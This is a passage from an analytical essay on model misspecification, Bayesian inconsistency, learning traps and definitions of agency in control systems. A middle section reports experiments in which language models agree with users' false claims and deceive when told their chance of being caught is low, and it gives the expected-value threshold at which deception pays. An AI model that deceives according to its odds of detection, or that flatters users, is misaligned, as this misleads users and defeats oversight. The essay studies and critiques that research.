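Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, give a more formal defence of using standard methods even when the model may be wrong. They judge an estimator by its worst-case loss over all the ways the data might really arise, with a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the researcher's model. Under squared-error loss, and with no further constraints on how the model might be wrong, maximum likelihood remains optimal in large samples. Maximum likelihood picks the hypothesis that gives the data the highest probability, so it too converges on the KL-closest one. The result assumes that the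 quantity of interest, such as the average effect of a drug, has a true value even if the model is wrong. The KL penalty also measures closeness to the model in a way that suits maximum likelihood.

The hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence may not be the best one for other purposes. If the coin's true bias is 0.54, the posterior still goes to the 30 per cent hypothesis, because 0.54 is below the tie at 0.561. Someone who uses that hypothesis to predict each toss will always call tails and be wrong 54 per cent of the time on average. The 80 per cent hypothesis is further from the truth in KL terms, but someone using it would call heads and be right more often than not.

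False precision is a separate problem, and it also affects non-Bayesian methods. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, study how to certify the reliability of several AI agents working in sequence. Multiplying the agents' individual success rates assumes that they fail independently. When the researchers ran two copies of one language model in a two-agent handoff, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions where at least one failed. The researchers prove that fitting a standard model of the dependence and putting a statistical margin around the estimate can still fail, because the gap between the estimate and the truth stays constant while the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. With enough data, the supposedly safe lower bound lies above the true reliability.

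### Half the data on a single point

In all these examples, the learner finds the best of its hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen found an ordinary-looking problem in which it doesn't, at least with any reasonable amount of data.

The learner fits a curve to pairs (x, y), assuming that y is a polynomial in x plus noise whose variance is the same everywhere. The polynomial's degree can be anything from 0 to 50, and the prior favours low degrees. In the simplest version of the experiment, the true process generates each data point according to a fair coin toss. On heads, x is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero.

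This setup seems about as favorable to a learner as one with a wrong model can be. The true curve is the flat line y = 0, the simplest in the class. The model's only mistake is to assume constant noise, when half the points have none. The KL-closest hypothesis is the flat line with a noise variance halfway between the two real ones. It is also the best hypothesis for squared error, and its noise variance equals its average squared error. The prior puts more than half its probability on degree 0.

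The posterior nevertheless moves to complicated curves. After 100 points, its average prediction wiggles visibly around the flat line, and its squared error is far worse than that of the hypothesis the learner initially favoured. The learner does very well if it discards the points at (0,0), even though they lie exactly on the curve it should find.

The main experiment replaces powers of x with 50 separate input variables, of which only four matter. The comparison with a correct model is the most informative part:

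| | Constant noise (model correct) | Half the points at zero (model wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | excellent | very bad until the sample is very large |
| Number of variables chosen | settles on the right four | far too many |
| Learner's estimate of its own error | accurate | overconfident |
| Effect of allowing 100 variables instead of 50 | almost none | recovery takes much longer |

The bottom row is the basis for the word "inconsistency" in the title. The learner eventually recovers with 50 variables but takes longer with 100, so Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that it would probably never recover with unlimited variables. They have not proved this for regression, although Grünwald and John Langford earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

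The two researchers admit that they chose the example to produce a failure, but the effect persists on a smaller scale when the easy points have a little noise of their own or lie somewhere else. Changing the prior mostly didn't help. One recommended prior worked when half the points were easy but failed badly when the share was slightly higher. Other standard ways of choosing a model's size, including the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria and several kinds of cross-validation, had severe problems on the same data. Rianne de Heide found the same overfitting in real records of maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and of air pollution in London.

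### How a mixture beats its members

Grünwald and van Ommen explain the failure by distinguishing two kinds of misspecification. Misspecification is "bad" if some weighted average of the hypotheses is closer to the truth, in KL divergence, than any single hypothesis is, and "benign" otherwise.

If the hypotheses for the coin are 30 and 80 per cent, the misspecification is bad, because a 60:40 average gives exactly 50 per cent, the true chance. If they are 60 and 90 per cent, it is benign, because every average is further from 50 per cent than the 60 per cent hypothesis is. Bad misspecification doesn't guarantee failure, and the learner with only two hypotheses still finds the closer one. But when the data are independent and the prior puts enough weight near the best hypothesis, the posterior can fail to find that hypothesis only if the misspecification is bad.

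The reason lies in how Bayes' rule scores a group of hypotheses, such as all the polynomials of degree 20. Before each observation, the group makes a prediction by averaging its members, weighted by their current probabilities. The group's posterior probability depends on its prior and on the total log-loss of these averaged predictions. In the regression problem, the averages work out like this:

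1. A single hypothesis has to use one noise variance everywhere. The flat line's compromise is too wide at x = 0 and too narrow elsewhere.
2. The fifty or so points at (0,0) force every well-fitting complicated curve through almost the same spot. Away from it, the curves disagree.
3. Their averaged prediction is therefore narrow at x = 0 and wide elsewhere, which resembles the truth, although no member of the group has this shape.
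4. The average earns an excellent log-loss at the easy points, and the complicated groups gain probability.

Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. Log-loss measures how many bits a code based on the predictions would need to store the data, and here the average compresses the data better than the best hypothesis in the class. In one run, the average was ahead by more than 30 nats by about the ninetieth observation. If the learner's model and prior had been right, the chance of such a lead would have been below e⁻³⁰, less than one in ten trillion. The experimenters could measure the lead because they knew the best hypothesis in advance, which a working statistician wouldn't.

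This also explains how the learner could predict badly without contradicting a theorem of Andrew Barron's. The theorem guarantees that the averaged predictions will do about as well in log-loss as the best hypothesis, or better, even if the model is wrong, and they did. But a good log-loss implies a good squared error only for single members of the class, and the average is not a member. So the learner did well in log-loss, which Bayes' rule uses, but badly in squared error, which its users cared about.

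### Slowing the update

The proposed repair weakens the influence of the data. In place of the usual rule, the learner computes

posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the data under the hypothesis)^η

where η is a learning rate. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 nothing changes the prior. For a small enough η in the regression setting, the slowed posterior is mathematically identical to an ordinary posterior over a different set of hypotheses, one which does contain the truth. The usual convergence theorems then apply.

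How small η has to be depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to find it from the data. The method, called SafeBayes, works through these steps:

1. List candidate rates, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order, computing the slowed posterior before each new observation.
3. Pick a hypothesis at random from that posterior and record its expected log-loss on the new observation.
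4. Choose the rate with the lowest total.

The third step is the important one because it scores hypotheses one at a time, so a set of bad hypotheses does not score well just because its average is good. The standard Bayesian way of choosing η scores the average instead, and in the experiments it failed about as badly as using no learning rate at all.

In the polynomial example, SafeBayes picked a rate of about 0.4 and stayed close to the flat line. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as much data as it did with a correct model, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. With a correct model, it was usually only slightly worse than standard Bayes, and in one regression setting it was better because the prior was set for much larger effects than the real ones.

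The price is slower learning, by a factor of roughly 1/η, and a great deal of extra computation. SafeBayes also aims only at the KL-closest hypothesis, which is the wrong target for some purposes. In the coin example, a rate of 0.4 cuts the odds after 100 tosses from 800,000 to 1 to about 230 to 1. The learner is less sure of its false belief but is still heading for it, since no learning rate can supply a missing hypothesis. (Infra-Bayesianism, which plans with sets of probability distributions, tries to do without the assumption that one hypothesis is true.)

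### How small is a small error?

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan, 2015) proves that a nearly correct model need not give nearly correct beliefs, under some common definitions of "nearly". For continuous quantities, a slight change to the model and prior can produce almost any posterior conclusion, however much data the learner has, so two people with almost identical models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

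A single measurement can show the mechanism. Suppose a sensor reads 0.352417, and hypotheses A and B both spread their probability smoothly over the range from 0 to 1. A is then edited to give zero probability to an interval a millionth wide around that reading, with the probability moved elsewhere in the range. No event's probability changes by more than about a millionth, but the actual reading is now impossible under A, so A's posterior probability is zero. With more data, the same edit around every data point works if the measurements are precise enough.

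One objection is that the theorems depend on how closeness is measured. They use total variation, which is the largest difference in probability that two models give to any event, or agreement on a finite number of averages. But the KL divergence of the original A from the edited A is infinite, because the edited version rules out something that the original allows. If two models must agree to within 1 per cent on the probability of every outcome, one observation can't move their conclusions far apart. The edit also looks contrived, since it requires knowing the reading beforehand.

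I don't think this disposes of the theorems entirely.

A sufficiently small change to a model can't be detected from a finite data set, so anyone who relies on the stricter kind of closeness is assuming that it holds. Owhadi and colleagues find Bayesian inference robust when only a finite number of outcomes is possible, and the theorems do not show that it usually breaks down in practice.

Jin's 2026 paper gives an example in which the error is small even in KL divergence and is not tailored to the data. A worker has had poor results and explains them with two numbers between 0 and 1, one for ability and one for circumstances. Two explanations fit the results equally well. Either ability is zero, whatever the circumstances, or ability and circumstances both equal a particular threshold, at which their effects cancel out.

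Since the explanations fit equally well, the posterior favors the one surrounded by a larger set of parameter values that fit almost as well. Jin measures this with the local learning coefficient λ, which describes how fast that set shrinks as the required fit gets tighter. After t observations, the posterior weight near an explanation is roughly t^(−λ), so the explanation with the lower λ comes to dominate as t grows. An explanation has a low λ if it needs few exact coincidences, or if its coincidences need to hold only loosely.

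The misspecification enters through an extra signal. The worker's model allows its mean to be zero or negative, but the true mean is τ. In one version of the example, the coefficients are:

| | Zero ability | Cancelling circumstances | Long-run belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 (model correct) | 1/2 | 5/12 | circumstances |
| τ > 0, however small | 1/2 | 2/3 | ability |

Any τ > 0 flips the long-run belief from one explanation to the other, even though the best fit's KL divergence from the truth is only τ²/2, which can be arbitrarily small. But the odds grow only like t^(1/6), so a million observations shift them by a factor of about 10. A rough calculation suggests that the error begins to matter only after about 1/τ² observations, or 10,000 if τ is 0.01. A learner with a modest amount of data therefore wouldn't notice the flip.

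Small errors can also spoil learning from other people. In an example from *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), people choose in turn between options 0 and 1. They never see predecessors who chose 0, and see each predecessor who chose 1 with a probability just below one. They believe this probability is exactly one, so they assume every predecessor they can't see chose 0. The group would eventually learn the truth if its beliefs about visibility were correct, but it fails to learn it with even the smallest error of this kind.

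### When the learner's choices decide its data

Jin's two explanations predict the same results in the worker's present job but different results in a new one, so it matters which one the worker believes if the worker is thinking of changing jobs. A learner that acts sees only the consequences of what it does, so its beliefs about the consequences of other actions can be wrong without any data to correct them.

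Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo formalized this situation in 2016. An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is the best choice under some belief that gives probability only to the hypotheses KL-closest to the truth on the data that action produces. The action therefore generates the data that support the belief behind it.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a very simple example in which an AI system can either agree with a user's mistaken statement or honestly correct it. Each response has some chance of earning a reward. The system's model has a single parameter θ, which is the probability that agreement earns a reward, and the probability for honesty is set to 1 − θ. The model therefore can't represent a world in which both responses are likely to earn a reward.

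Suppose agreement is actually rewarded 60 per cent of the time and honesty 90 per cent. A system that always agrees fits θ = 0.6, which implies that honesty would be rewarded only 40 per cent of the time, so it keeps agreeing. Its estimate for agreement is exactly right and it never tries honesty, so its data never contradict its false estimate for honesty. A system that always corrects the user fits θ = 0.1 and likewise keeps being honest. Both actions are Berk–Nash equilibria, although honesty is rewarded more often.

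Trying the other action now and then seems the obvious cure. With the wrong model, a little of it isn't enough. If the system is honest one time in ten, it sees honesty pay off nine times out of ten, but the best-fitting value is

θ = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.55

and agreement still looks better, at 55 per cent against 45. The system would have to be honest more than a fifth of the time before its belief tipped over. Here the data do contradict the belief, but the system has no hypothesis that would fit them. A learner with a separate parameter for each action would escape with far less experimentation.

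Learning can also fail when the truth is among the hypotheses. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) proves that, even in this case, learning can remain near an incorrect Berk–Nash equilibrium if the learner's beliefs start close to that equilibrium. An adaptive controller has a related problem before a burst, because its own steady output gives it little information.

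A learner may also never settle on one belief or one action. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that some of the conditions that guarantee convergence to a single belief exclude problems in which actions determine what the learner observes. In those problems, beliefs may stay mixed indefinitely. Jin shows that an action can last only if it is a best response to a belief in the simplest and most robust of the best-fitting explanations. In one of Jin's examples, no action meets this condition, so the worker changes jobs forever, even in a version where the model is correct.

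### Testing the trap on language models

Xu and colleagues work out what their one-parameter system does for every pair of reward probabilities. Leaving aside the borderline cases, there are four outcomes:

| Agreement earns a reward | Honesty earns a reward | One-parameter system | System with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than half the time | less than half the time | agrees | agrees |
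| less than half the time | more than half the time | is honest | is honest |
| more than half the time | more than half the time | can stick with either | picks the better one |
| less than half the time | less than half the time | switches back and forth | picks the better one |

A system with a correct model is reliably honest as long as honesty is rewarded more often than agreement. The one-parameter system is reliably honest only if honesty is rewarded more than half the time and agreement less than half the time. The same mathematics applies to hallucination if we replace agreement with fluent falsehood and honesty with accuracy.

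The researchers then tested six language models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT. A simulated user asserted something false, for example that the earth is flat, and the model chose between AGREE and CORRECT. The researchers instructed it to maximise a user satisfaction score and to look at what had earned rewards so far. Each run lasted 50 rounds, with the last ten visible to the model, and the researchers repeated the runs across a ten-by-ten grid of reward probabilities.

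The results broadly follow the table. The models were almost always honest when the reward for honesty was high and the reward for agreement was low, and they agreed nearly all the time when the rewards were reversed. Results varied a lot between runs when both rewards were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

This pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. A simpler rule that needs no false model of the world, "repeat what just worked, switch after a failure", would also produce long runs of one action when both give high rewards and constant switching when both give low rewards. A better test would be to ask the models what reward they expected from the action they had not been taking. The experiment also changed only the text in front of the models and not their weights, so it provides little direct evidence about whether training on human feedback creates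 such traps.

The second part of *Epistemic Traps* concerns deception. Honesty earns a certain 10 points, while deception earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if someone catches it. Deception is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below

(100 − 10) / (100 − (−100)) = 0.45

Suppose the agent can only believe that its chance of being caught lies within a fixed range. If the whole range is below 0.45, it will keep deceiving even if it gets caught every time, because its belief can't rise above the range. If the whole range is above 0.45, it never deceives. If the range includes values on both sides, an honest agent may stay honest, but only while it remains pessimistic about the risk of being caught, which it never tests.

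In the experiments, models with an "overconfident" range of 0 to 0.1 deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. Models with a "pessimistic" range of 0.9 to 1 almost never did, even when there was no risk. Those with a range of 0.1 to 0.6 fell in between, and often still deceived to some extent above the threshold. But the researchers set these ranges through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The results may therefore mostly show that models act on the information about risk in their instructions, rather than that they have hypotheses they cannot revise.

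Xu and colleagues use these results to propose "subjective model engineering", which means building AI systems that cannot hold the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. For instance, a separate risk-assessment module might never report a chance of detection below some minimum. The misspecification then serves as a safety measure, and in their model it works whatever the true risk is.

The minimum is hard to choose. A minimum of 0.5 prevents deception in the experiment's game, where the threshold is 0.45. If successful deception earned 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 0.9, and deception could again be worthwhile for a system with the same minimum. The designer would need to know in advance the largest gain deception could offer, and any such limit is itself an assumption about the structure of the world.

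## What agency is and whether conventional systems lack it

The controllers and learners described so far adjust themselves, but only in ways that their designers laid down in advance. Researchers define "agent" in quite different ways, and whether these systems count as agents depends on the definition. So does whether an agent would have coped with the missing pole or the missing hypothesis.

### A mouse on ice

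*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that turns what the system observes into what it does. The paper uses the example of a rock blocking a pipe to separate agents from things that produce a good result by accident. The rock reduces the flow because it happens to be the right size, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

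Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, choosing whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it chooses left. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 and gives the mouse enough rounds to learn this. The two probabilities of finding the cheese swap, and a mouse that starts choosing left has adapted its policy.

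Further experiments show what the mouse is after:

- The experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. If changes to the ice then stop affecting the mouse's choice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.
- The experimenter disconnects the choice from its effects, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it does. Moving the cheese should now make no difference to the choice. If it still does, the behaviour is a reaction to the cheese and not a decision aimed at getting it.

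Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that works out, from experimental data, which variables are decisions and which are goals. To prove the algorithm correct, they assume that every agent responds to every intervention with the best possible policy, which no real mouse does.

### Rewiring the heater

Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when the room falls below 20 degrees. In a cold spell it runs the heater longer, but by the same rule. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat turns it on at 19 degrees, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on indefinitely. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. They add that designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a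 system learns a policy from rewards, the same way. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is usually frozen and would not adapt.

The digger wasp is an old example of mechanical behaviour in animals. In 1879 the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described how a wasp brings paralysed prey to its burrow, leaves it near the entrance, goes inside, and then comes out to drag it in. If someone moves the prey while the wasp is inside, the wasp puts it back near the entrance and goes in again. As the story is usually told, this can go on indefinitely. The wasp fails the test for this change, because it keeps the same routine even though leaving the prey outside no longer has its usual result. It might still pass for other changes. And if the thermostat's designers count as part of an agent, then perhaps so does natural selection, which could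 alter the routine over many generations if thieves kept moving the prey.

The adaptive controller from the Rohrs simulations only partly qualifies as an agent. If the actuator weakens, so that the 2 in the designer's model dy/dt = −y + 2u becomes a 1, the ideal gains change from k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 to k_y = −2 and k_r = 3. The update law adjusts the gains until the output follows the reference model again, so the controller adapts its policy when the effect of its actions changes.

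If the actuator is reversed, the 2 becomes −2. With k_y still at −1 and no command, the plant obeys dy/dt = −y + 2y = y, so any small deviation grows. The controller keeps adapting, but without a command its update law can only lower k_y, and each decrease makes the deviation grow faster. By the time k_y reaches −2, the equation is dy/dt = 3y.

An engineer called in would notice that the heater cools or that the actuator runs backwards, and would swap two wires. One can also just explain a change to an engineer, as Kenton and colleagues point out about humans in general.

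The adaptive controller could also be said to have a fixed policy, because its update law never changes and so a single rule maps past measurements to present control inputs. The same is true of a reinforcement learning algorithm, and arguably of a brain. Kenton and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing settled behaviour over many repetitions and counting whatever changes between repetitions as a change of policy. They also accept that the classification depends on which variables the modeller includes. For example, if the model omits the true goal, the method will label one of that goal's causes as the goal.

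### Adaptation with and without a model of outcomes

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, start from the same definition and make it stricter. For what they call functional agency, a system has to meet three conditions:

- It generates actions towards some objective, using information from its environment.
- It represents how actions relate to outcomes.
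- It adapts when that relationship changes, in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

Each condition comes in degrees. For instance, the outcome model may contain only correlations, predict the effects of interventions, or support reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Miehling and colleagues rate a self-driving car and an advanced robotic gripper at the middle level and humans at the top. They put large language models at the bottom, which seems too low for a current AI agent that runs a program, reads the error and tries something else. They exclude the thermostat because it has no outcome model and does not adapt.

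The requirement for an outcome model makes a difference to adaptive controllers. The one in the Rohrs simulations stores two gains and nothing about what its inputs do to the plant, while the one in Åström's bursting example stores an estimate of the plant's own coefficient. Only Åström's has something like an outcome model, although an observer watching both from outside might see equally good adaptation. (Whether good control always requires a model, as the "good regulator" theorem is often taken to show, is a separate question.)

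Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents, which generate a policy, from systems that only execute one. An adaptive controller is not an agent because it only adjusts numbers within a control law whose structure is fixed, and neither is a spacecraft that only follows prepared contingency plans. An agent works out a course of action after it receives a goal, without a complete model of the task from its designers. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) instead classifies systems by where their abilities come from. It calls a system "agentic" if its competence lies in workflows that engineers built around it, and reserves "agentive" for systems whose goals, self-regulation and learning are internal. A language model that relies on external scripts to store its memories and decide when to stop could be an agent by Foster's definition without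 being agentive.

### From brittleness to missing agency

An early version of the argument comes from Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*. They object that control architectures work only if the environment, and the ways of achieving the mission in it, are well defined beforehand. Such systems can't adapt once they leave the lab and the environment departs from its specification. In its general form, the argument runs:

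1. To be an agent is to respond when one's actions come to have different consequences.
2. A conventional control system responds only to changes for which its designer provided a parameter.
3. So outside that range the system does not adapt and is not an agent. Its designer does the adapting.

The claim about conventional systems is false if "respond" just means coping. Integral control, one of the most common techniques in engineering, is a counterexample. Take the plant dy/dt = −y + u + d, where d is a constant disturbance such as the effect of an open window. Ordinary feedback with gain K settles with an error of (r − d)/(1 + K). An integral controller adds up the error over time and sets

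u = k∫(r − y)dt

with k positive. This loop is stable, and it can settle only when u stops changing, which requires r − y to be zero. The error therefore vanishes for any constant d, whether the cause is an open window or something the designer never thought of. The controller also copes with some changes in what its actions do. If the heater loses half its power, the integral keeps growing until the input is twice as large.

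But the integral controller isn't an agent on the usual reading, because it applies the same rule throughout. If someone unplugs the heater, so that the controller's choice is disconnected from its effects as with the mouse, its output still rises in a cold room and falls in a hot one, although this no longer achieves anything. An agent that had learned the heater was unplugged would have no reason to react. An adaptive controller would fail this test too, since its gains keep changing when its actuator is disconnected. The adaptive controller therefore fits the informal definition over a limited range of changes, but not the strict version.

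Integral control fails when the heater's effect is reversed. The poles then solve s² + s − k = 0, which has a positive root for every positive k, so the controller drives the room away from its target. It would be more accurate to claim that a conventional system copes only with changes that preserve certain features of the loop, such as the direction of the heater's effect.

The same is true of systems that nobody would call conventional. Every learner that can run on a computer has some pattern it will never learn to predict. Foster says that even the most open-ended AI agents are still limited by their available actions, interfaces, permissions and computing power. Human engineers also have blind spots, as the MIT rule showed. If a system had to adapt to every possible change to count as an agent, there would be no agents.

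Agency makes more sense as relative to a range of changes. The adaptive controller has agency when its actuator weakens but not when the actuator is reversed, while the engineer has it in both cases. On this reading, the argument's conclusion is correct but modest, because saying that a system lacks agency outside its range adds little to saying that it doesn't adapt there.

Agents that deliberate can also be brittle. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) examines agents in which a language model does the reasoning and separate software handles memory, permissions, retries and running tools. The two communicate through text in a fixed format. Seemingly superficial changes to the prompt template or the format of the tool descriptions can alter the agent's behaviour considerably, even when the task is the same. Such an agent can change its plan when told that the heater now cools, but then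 fail because someone renamed a field. The paper also warns that a model trained on records of what people did may describe a plan fluently but judge its feasibility poorly.

So the argument does not show that brittleness comes from a lack of agency. A fixed structure can cause both brittleness and a lack of agency, but integral control handles many unexpected conditions without agency, and an agent that deliberates can still be fragile. The argument's useful observation is that the designer does the adapting, which can be too slow. The first Rohrs run became unstable within 20 seconds, and an engineer will usually need much longer than that to notice the problem, diagnose it and redesign the controller.

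### Ashby's homeostat

In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could recover from something very like the rewired heater without an engineer's help. He started from the idea that an organism has essential variables, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for it to survive. Ordinary feedback keeps them there as long as its settings suit the environment. Ashby added a second feedback loop that changes those settings. When an essential variable leaves its limits, the settings jump to new values and keep jumping until the variables stay within their limits. He calls such a system ultrastable in *Design for a Brain*.

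Ashby finished the machine in 1948 and called it the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent out a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre, and this current turned the magnets of the other three units. Each current entering a unit passed through components that set its strength and direction. Ashby mounted these components on a 25-position rotary switch and took their values from a published table of random numbers. If a magnet swung to about 45 degrees, a relay closed and the switch moved from position to position until the magnet came back. The four switches gave the machine 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations of settings.

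Ashby first ran a single unit connected to itself and reversed the connection by hand. The magnet moved away from the centre, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. With two units, when he reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, the switch compensated by reversing the effect of unit 2 on unit 1.

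After finishing the machine, Ashby tested it with complications he had not considered while building it. In one test, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, then searched until it found settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again because the new settings depended on the fibre.

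*Design for a Brain* compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot whose connections to the ailerons are reversed. The automatic pilot makes every roll worse and never corrects itself. An ultrastable pilot would make the roll worse only until it reached a set limit, and would then try other settings. Ashby thought one could "safely" connect such a pilot at random, which is optimistic because each failed setting lets the aircraft roll to the limit again. The roll that triggers a change has to be well short of the roll that would destroy the aircraft, a condition Ashby did state for living organisms.

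The homeostat is an agent by the definition of Kenton and colleagues, at least for a wide range of changes. The glass fibre also shows that a machine can adapt to something its designer did not specifically foresee. But it has no model of outcomes, so it lacks functional agency. Each new setting is a blind guess, no better on average than the one before. *Mortal Computation* (2023) notes that the homeostat could recover from a cut wire, although the parts that did the selecting had no understanding of the processes they controlled. (*Mortal Computation* also mentions later versions with more sophisticated learning and some ability to anticipate.)

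Blind search needs a large supply of settings, and Ashby's definition of an ultrastable system requires so many that their finite number can be ignored. This is a structural assumption, because if none of the homeostat's 390,625 combinations were stable in some new environment, it would keep switching forever. Ashby quotes the biologist Herbert Jennings, who had observed a similar process in single-celled animals and expected it to end in a favourable condition "provided such a condition exists".

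Even when a suitable setting exists, finding it may take far too long. If a fraction p of the settings is stable and the machine draws them at random, it needs 1/p trials on average. It needs two trials if half the settings work, but about a million if 20 connections must each have the right sign and each is right half the time. Ashby estimated that the designer of an ultrastable system with a thousand main variables needs to specify only about six things, whereas an ordinary linear system would need at least a thousand correctly adjusted parameters. The designer can know much less, but the machine then has to find a stable setting by trial.

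Some recent writers see ultrastability as more than a search procedure. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) treats essential variables as norms internal to the system, which would answer the old complaint that cybernetics reduced purpose to outward behaviour. This is only half right for the homeostat, because Ashby chose its limit of 45 degrees. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies the two-loop design to present-day AI agents, with a fast loop that handles routine disturbances using what the agent already knows. It also describes a second-order regulator that uses the first regulator's performance record to choose among control laws, but it can choose only from the laws already available.

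### More authority, more ways to become unstable

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define agency as authority over the control system while it is running. They separate it from autonomy, which is the ability to produce inputs without outside help. A thermostat is fully autonomous in this sense and has no agency. Their hierarchy has five levels, and most of the earlier examples fit somewhere in it:

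| Level | What the system may change while running | Resulting dynamics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | fixed | thermostat |
| 2 | its parameters and memory | time-varying | adaptive controller |
| 3 | which prepared controller or tool it uses | switched | homeostat |
| 4 | how its components are connected | hybrid (continuous motion with sudden jumps) | a controller that inserts a planner into its own loop |
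| 5 | its goals and overall design | hybrid, with a design that evolves | an engineer redesigning the controller |

A system can have authority without being responsive. A controller that altered its own gains at random, whatever happened, would be at Level 2 but would fail the mouse test.

Each level brings new ways for the loop to become unstable. Parameter drift is already possible at Level 2. At Level 3, a system can become unstable by switching too often, even if every controller it switches between is stable. Suppose each controller has a measure V of the plant's distance from its target, and V shrinks at a rate of at least γ while that controller is active. A plant state that is close to the target by one controller's measure may be further away by another's, so a switch can multiply the measured distance by up to some factor ν. If switches come too quickly, the distance grows more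 at the switches than it shrinks between them.

Adaptation and delay make this worse. Let ρ be the maximum speed of adaptation and L the sensitivity of V to it. Eslami and Yu prove that the plant settles if the average time between switches is longer than

ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

so a system that adapts faster has to switch more slowly. A total delay of up to τ̄, from computing, reasoning or waiting for a tool, takes a further βτ̄ off the rate, where β measures how much the loop suffers from delay. Levels 4 and 5 add similar charges for rearranging components and revising goals. Eslami and Yu describe the result as a stability budget, in which every kind of runtime decision draws on the same γ.

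They simulated switching between two controllers, with γ = 0.609, ν = 2.2, L = 0.8 and β = 2.5. Without adaptation or delay, the formula requires an average of 1.30 seconds between switches. In a run with slow adaptation, a delay of 0.03 seconds and 4 seconds between switches, the combined effect of adaptation, delay and switching subtracted 0.392 from γ. This left a margin of 0.217, and the plant settled. In another run they raised the adaptation rate from 0.15 to 3.5 and the delay to 0.2 seconds, and allowed a switch every 0.4 seconds. The combined effect exceeded γ by 4.66, and the plant became unstable. With these parameters, a delay of about 0.24 seconds would reduce the margin to zero by itself, and the delay from a language model that takes a second to answer would subtract about four times γ.

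The simulations illustrate the theory but don't test it closely. The unstable run was far beyond the limit. For the case without delay, Eslami and Yu put the observed boundary at about 1.2 seconds in one passage and 1.35 in another, both near the predicted 1.30. But their γ leaves out the part of the simulated plant that responds to delayed signals. Including it at zero delay lowers the slower controller's rate from 0.609 to about 0.10, so the close match may be partly luck.

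The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a system may exceed the budget and remain stable. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish when a language model makes the decisions. More importantly, the theorem assumes that every controller on the list already stabilises the real plant. The budget therefore accounts for the risks of switching but not its main benefit, the chance of finding a controller that works after the plant has changed and the old one has failed.

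## Whether coping with change requires a model of the world

Ashby's homeostat recovered from reversed connections although nothing inside it represented its surroundings. Yet Ashby later co-wrote the paper most often cited for the view that good control requires a model. Newer theorems support this view better, but their results depend heavily on their conditions. The opposite worry is that no model could ever be enough, because its builder has to decide beforehand what it can contain.

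### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, consider a regulator that responds to the state S of a system with an action R. State and action together determine an outcome Z. At an airport, S might be the positions of the aircraft and R the decisions of the control tower. Regulation is successful if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible:

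H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures unpredictability. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and one bit (with logarithms to base 2) if two outcomes are equally likely. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂.
2. In that state, shift a little probability towards the action whose outcome is more common overall. The distribution of outcomes becomes more uneven, so its entropy falls.
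3. The regulator was therefore not optimal after all. An optimal regulator can only randomise between actions that have the same outcome.
4. Always taking one of those actions leaves the entropy unchanged. The regulator is now a function from states to actions.

Conant and Ashby call such a function a model of the system. They acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, but call these "unnecessarily complex". So they prove the result only for the simplest optimal regulators, though they state it for every good regulator in their title.

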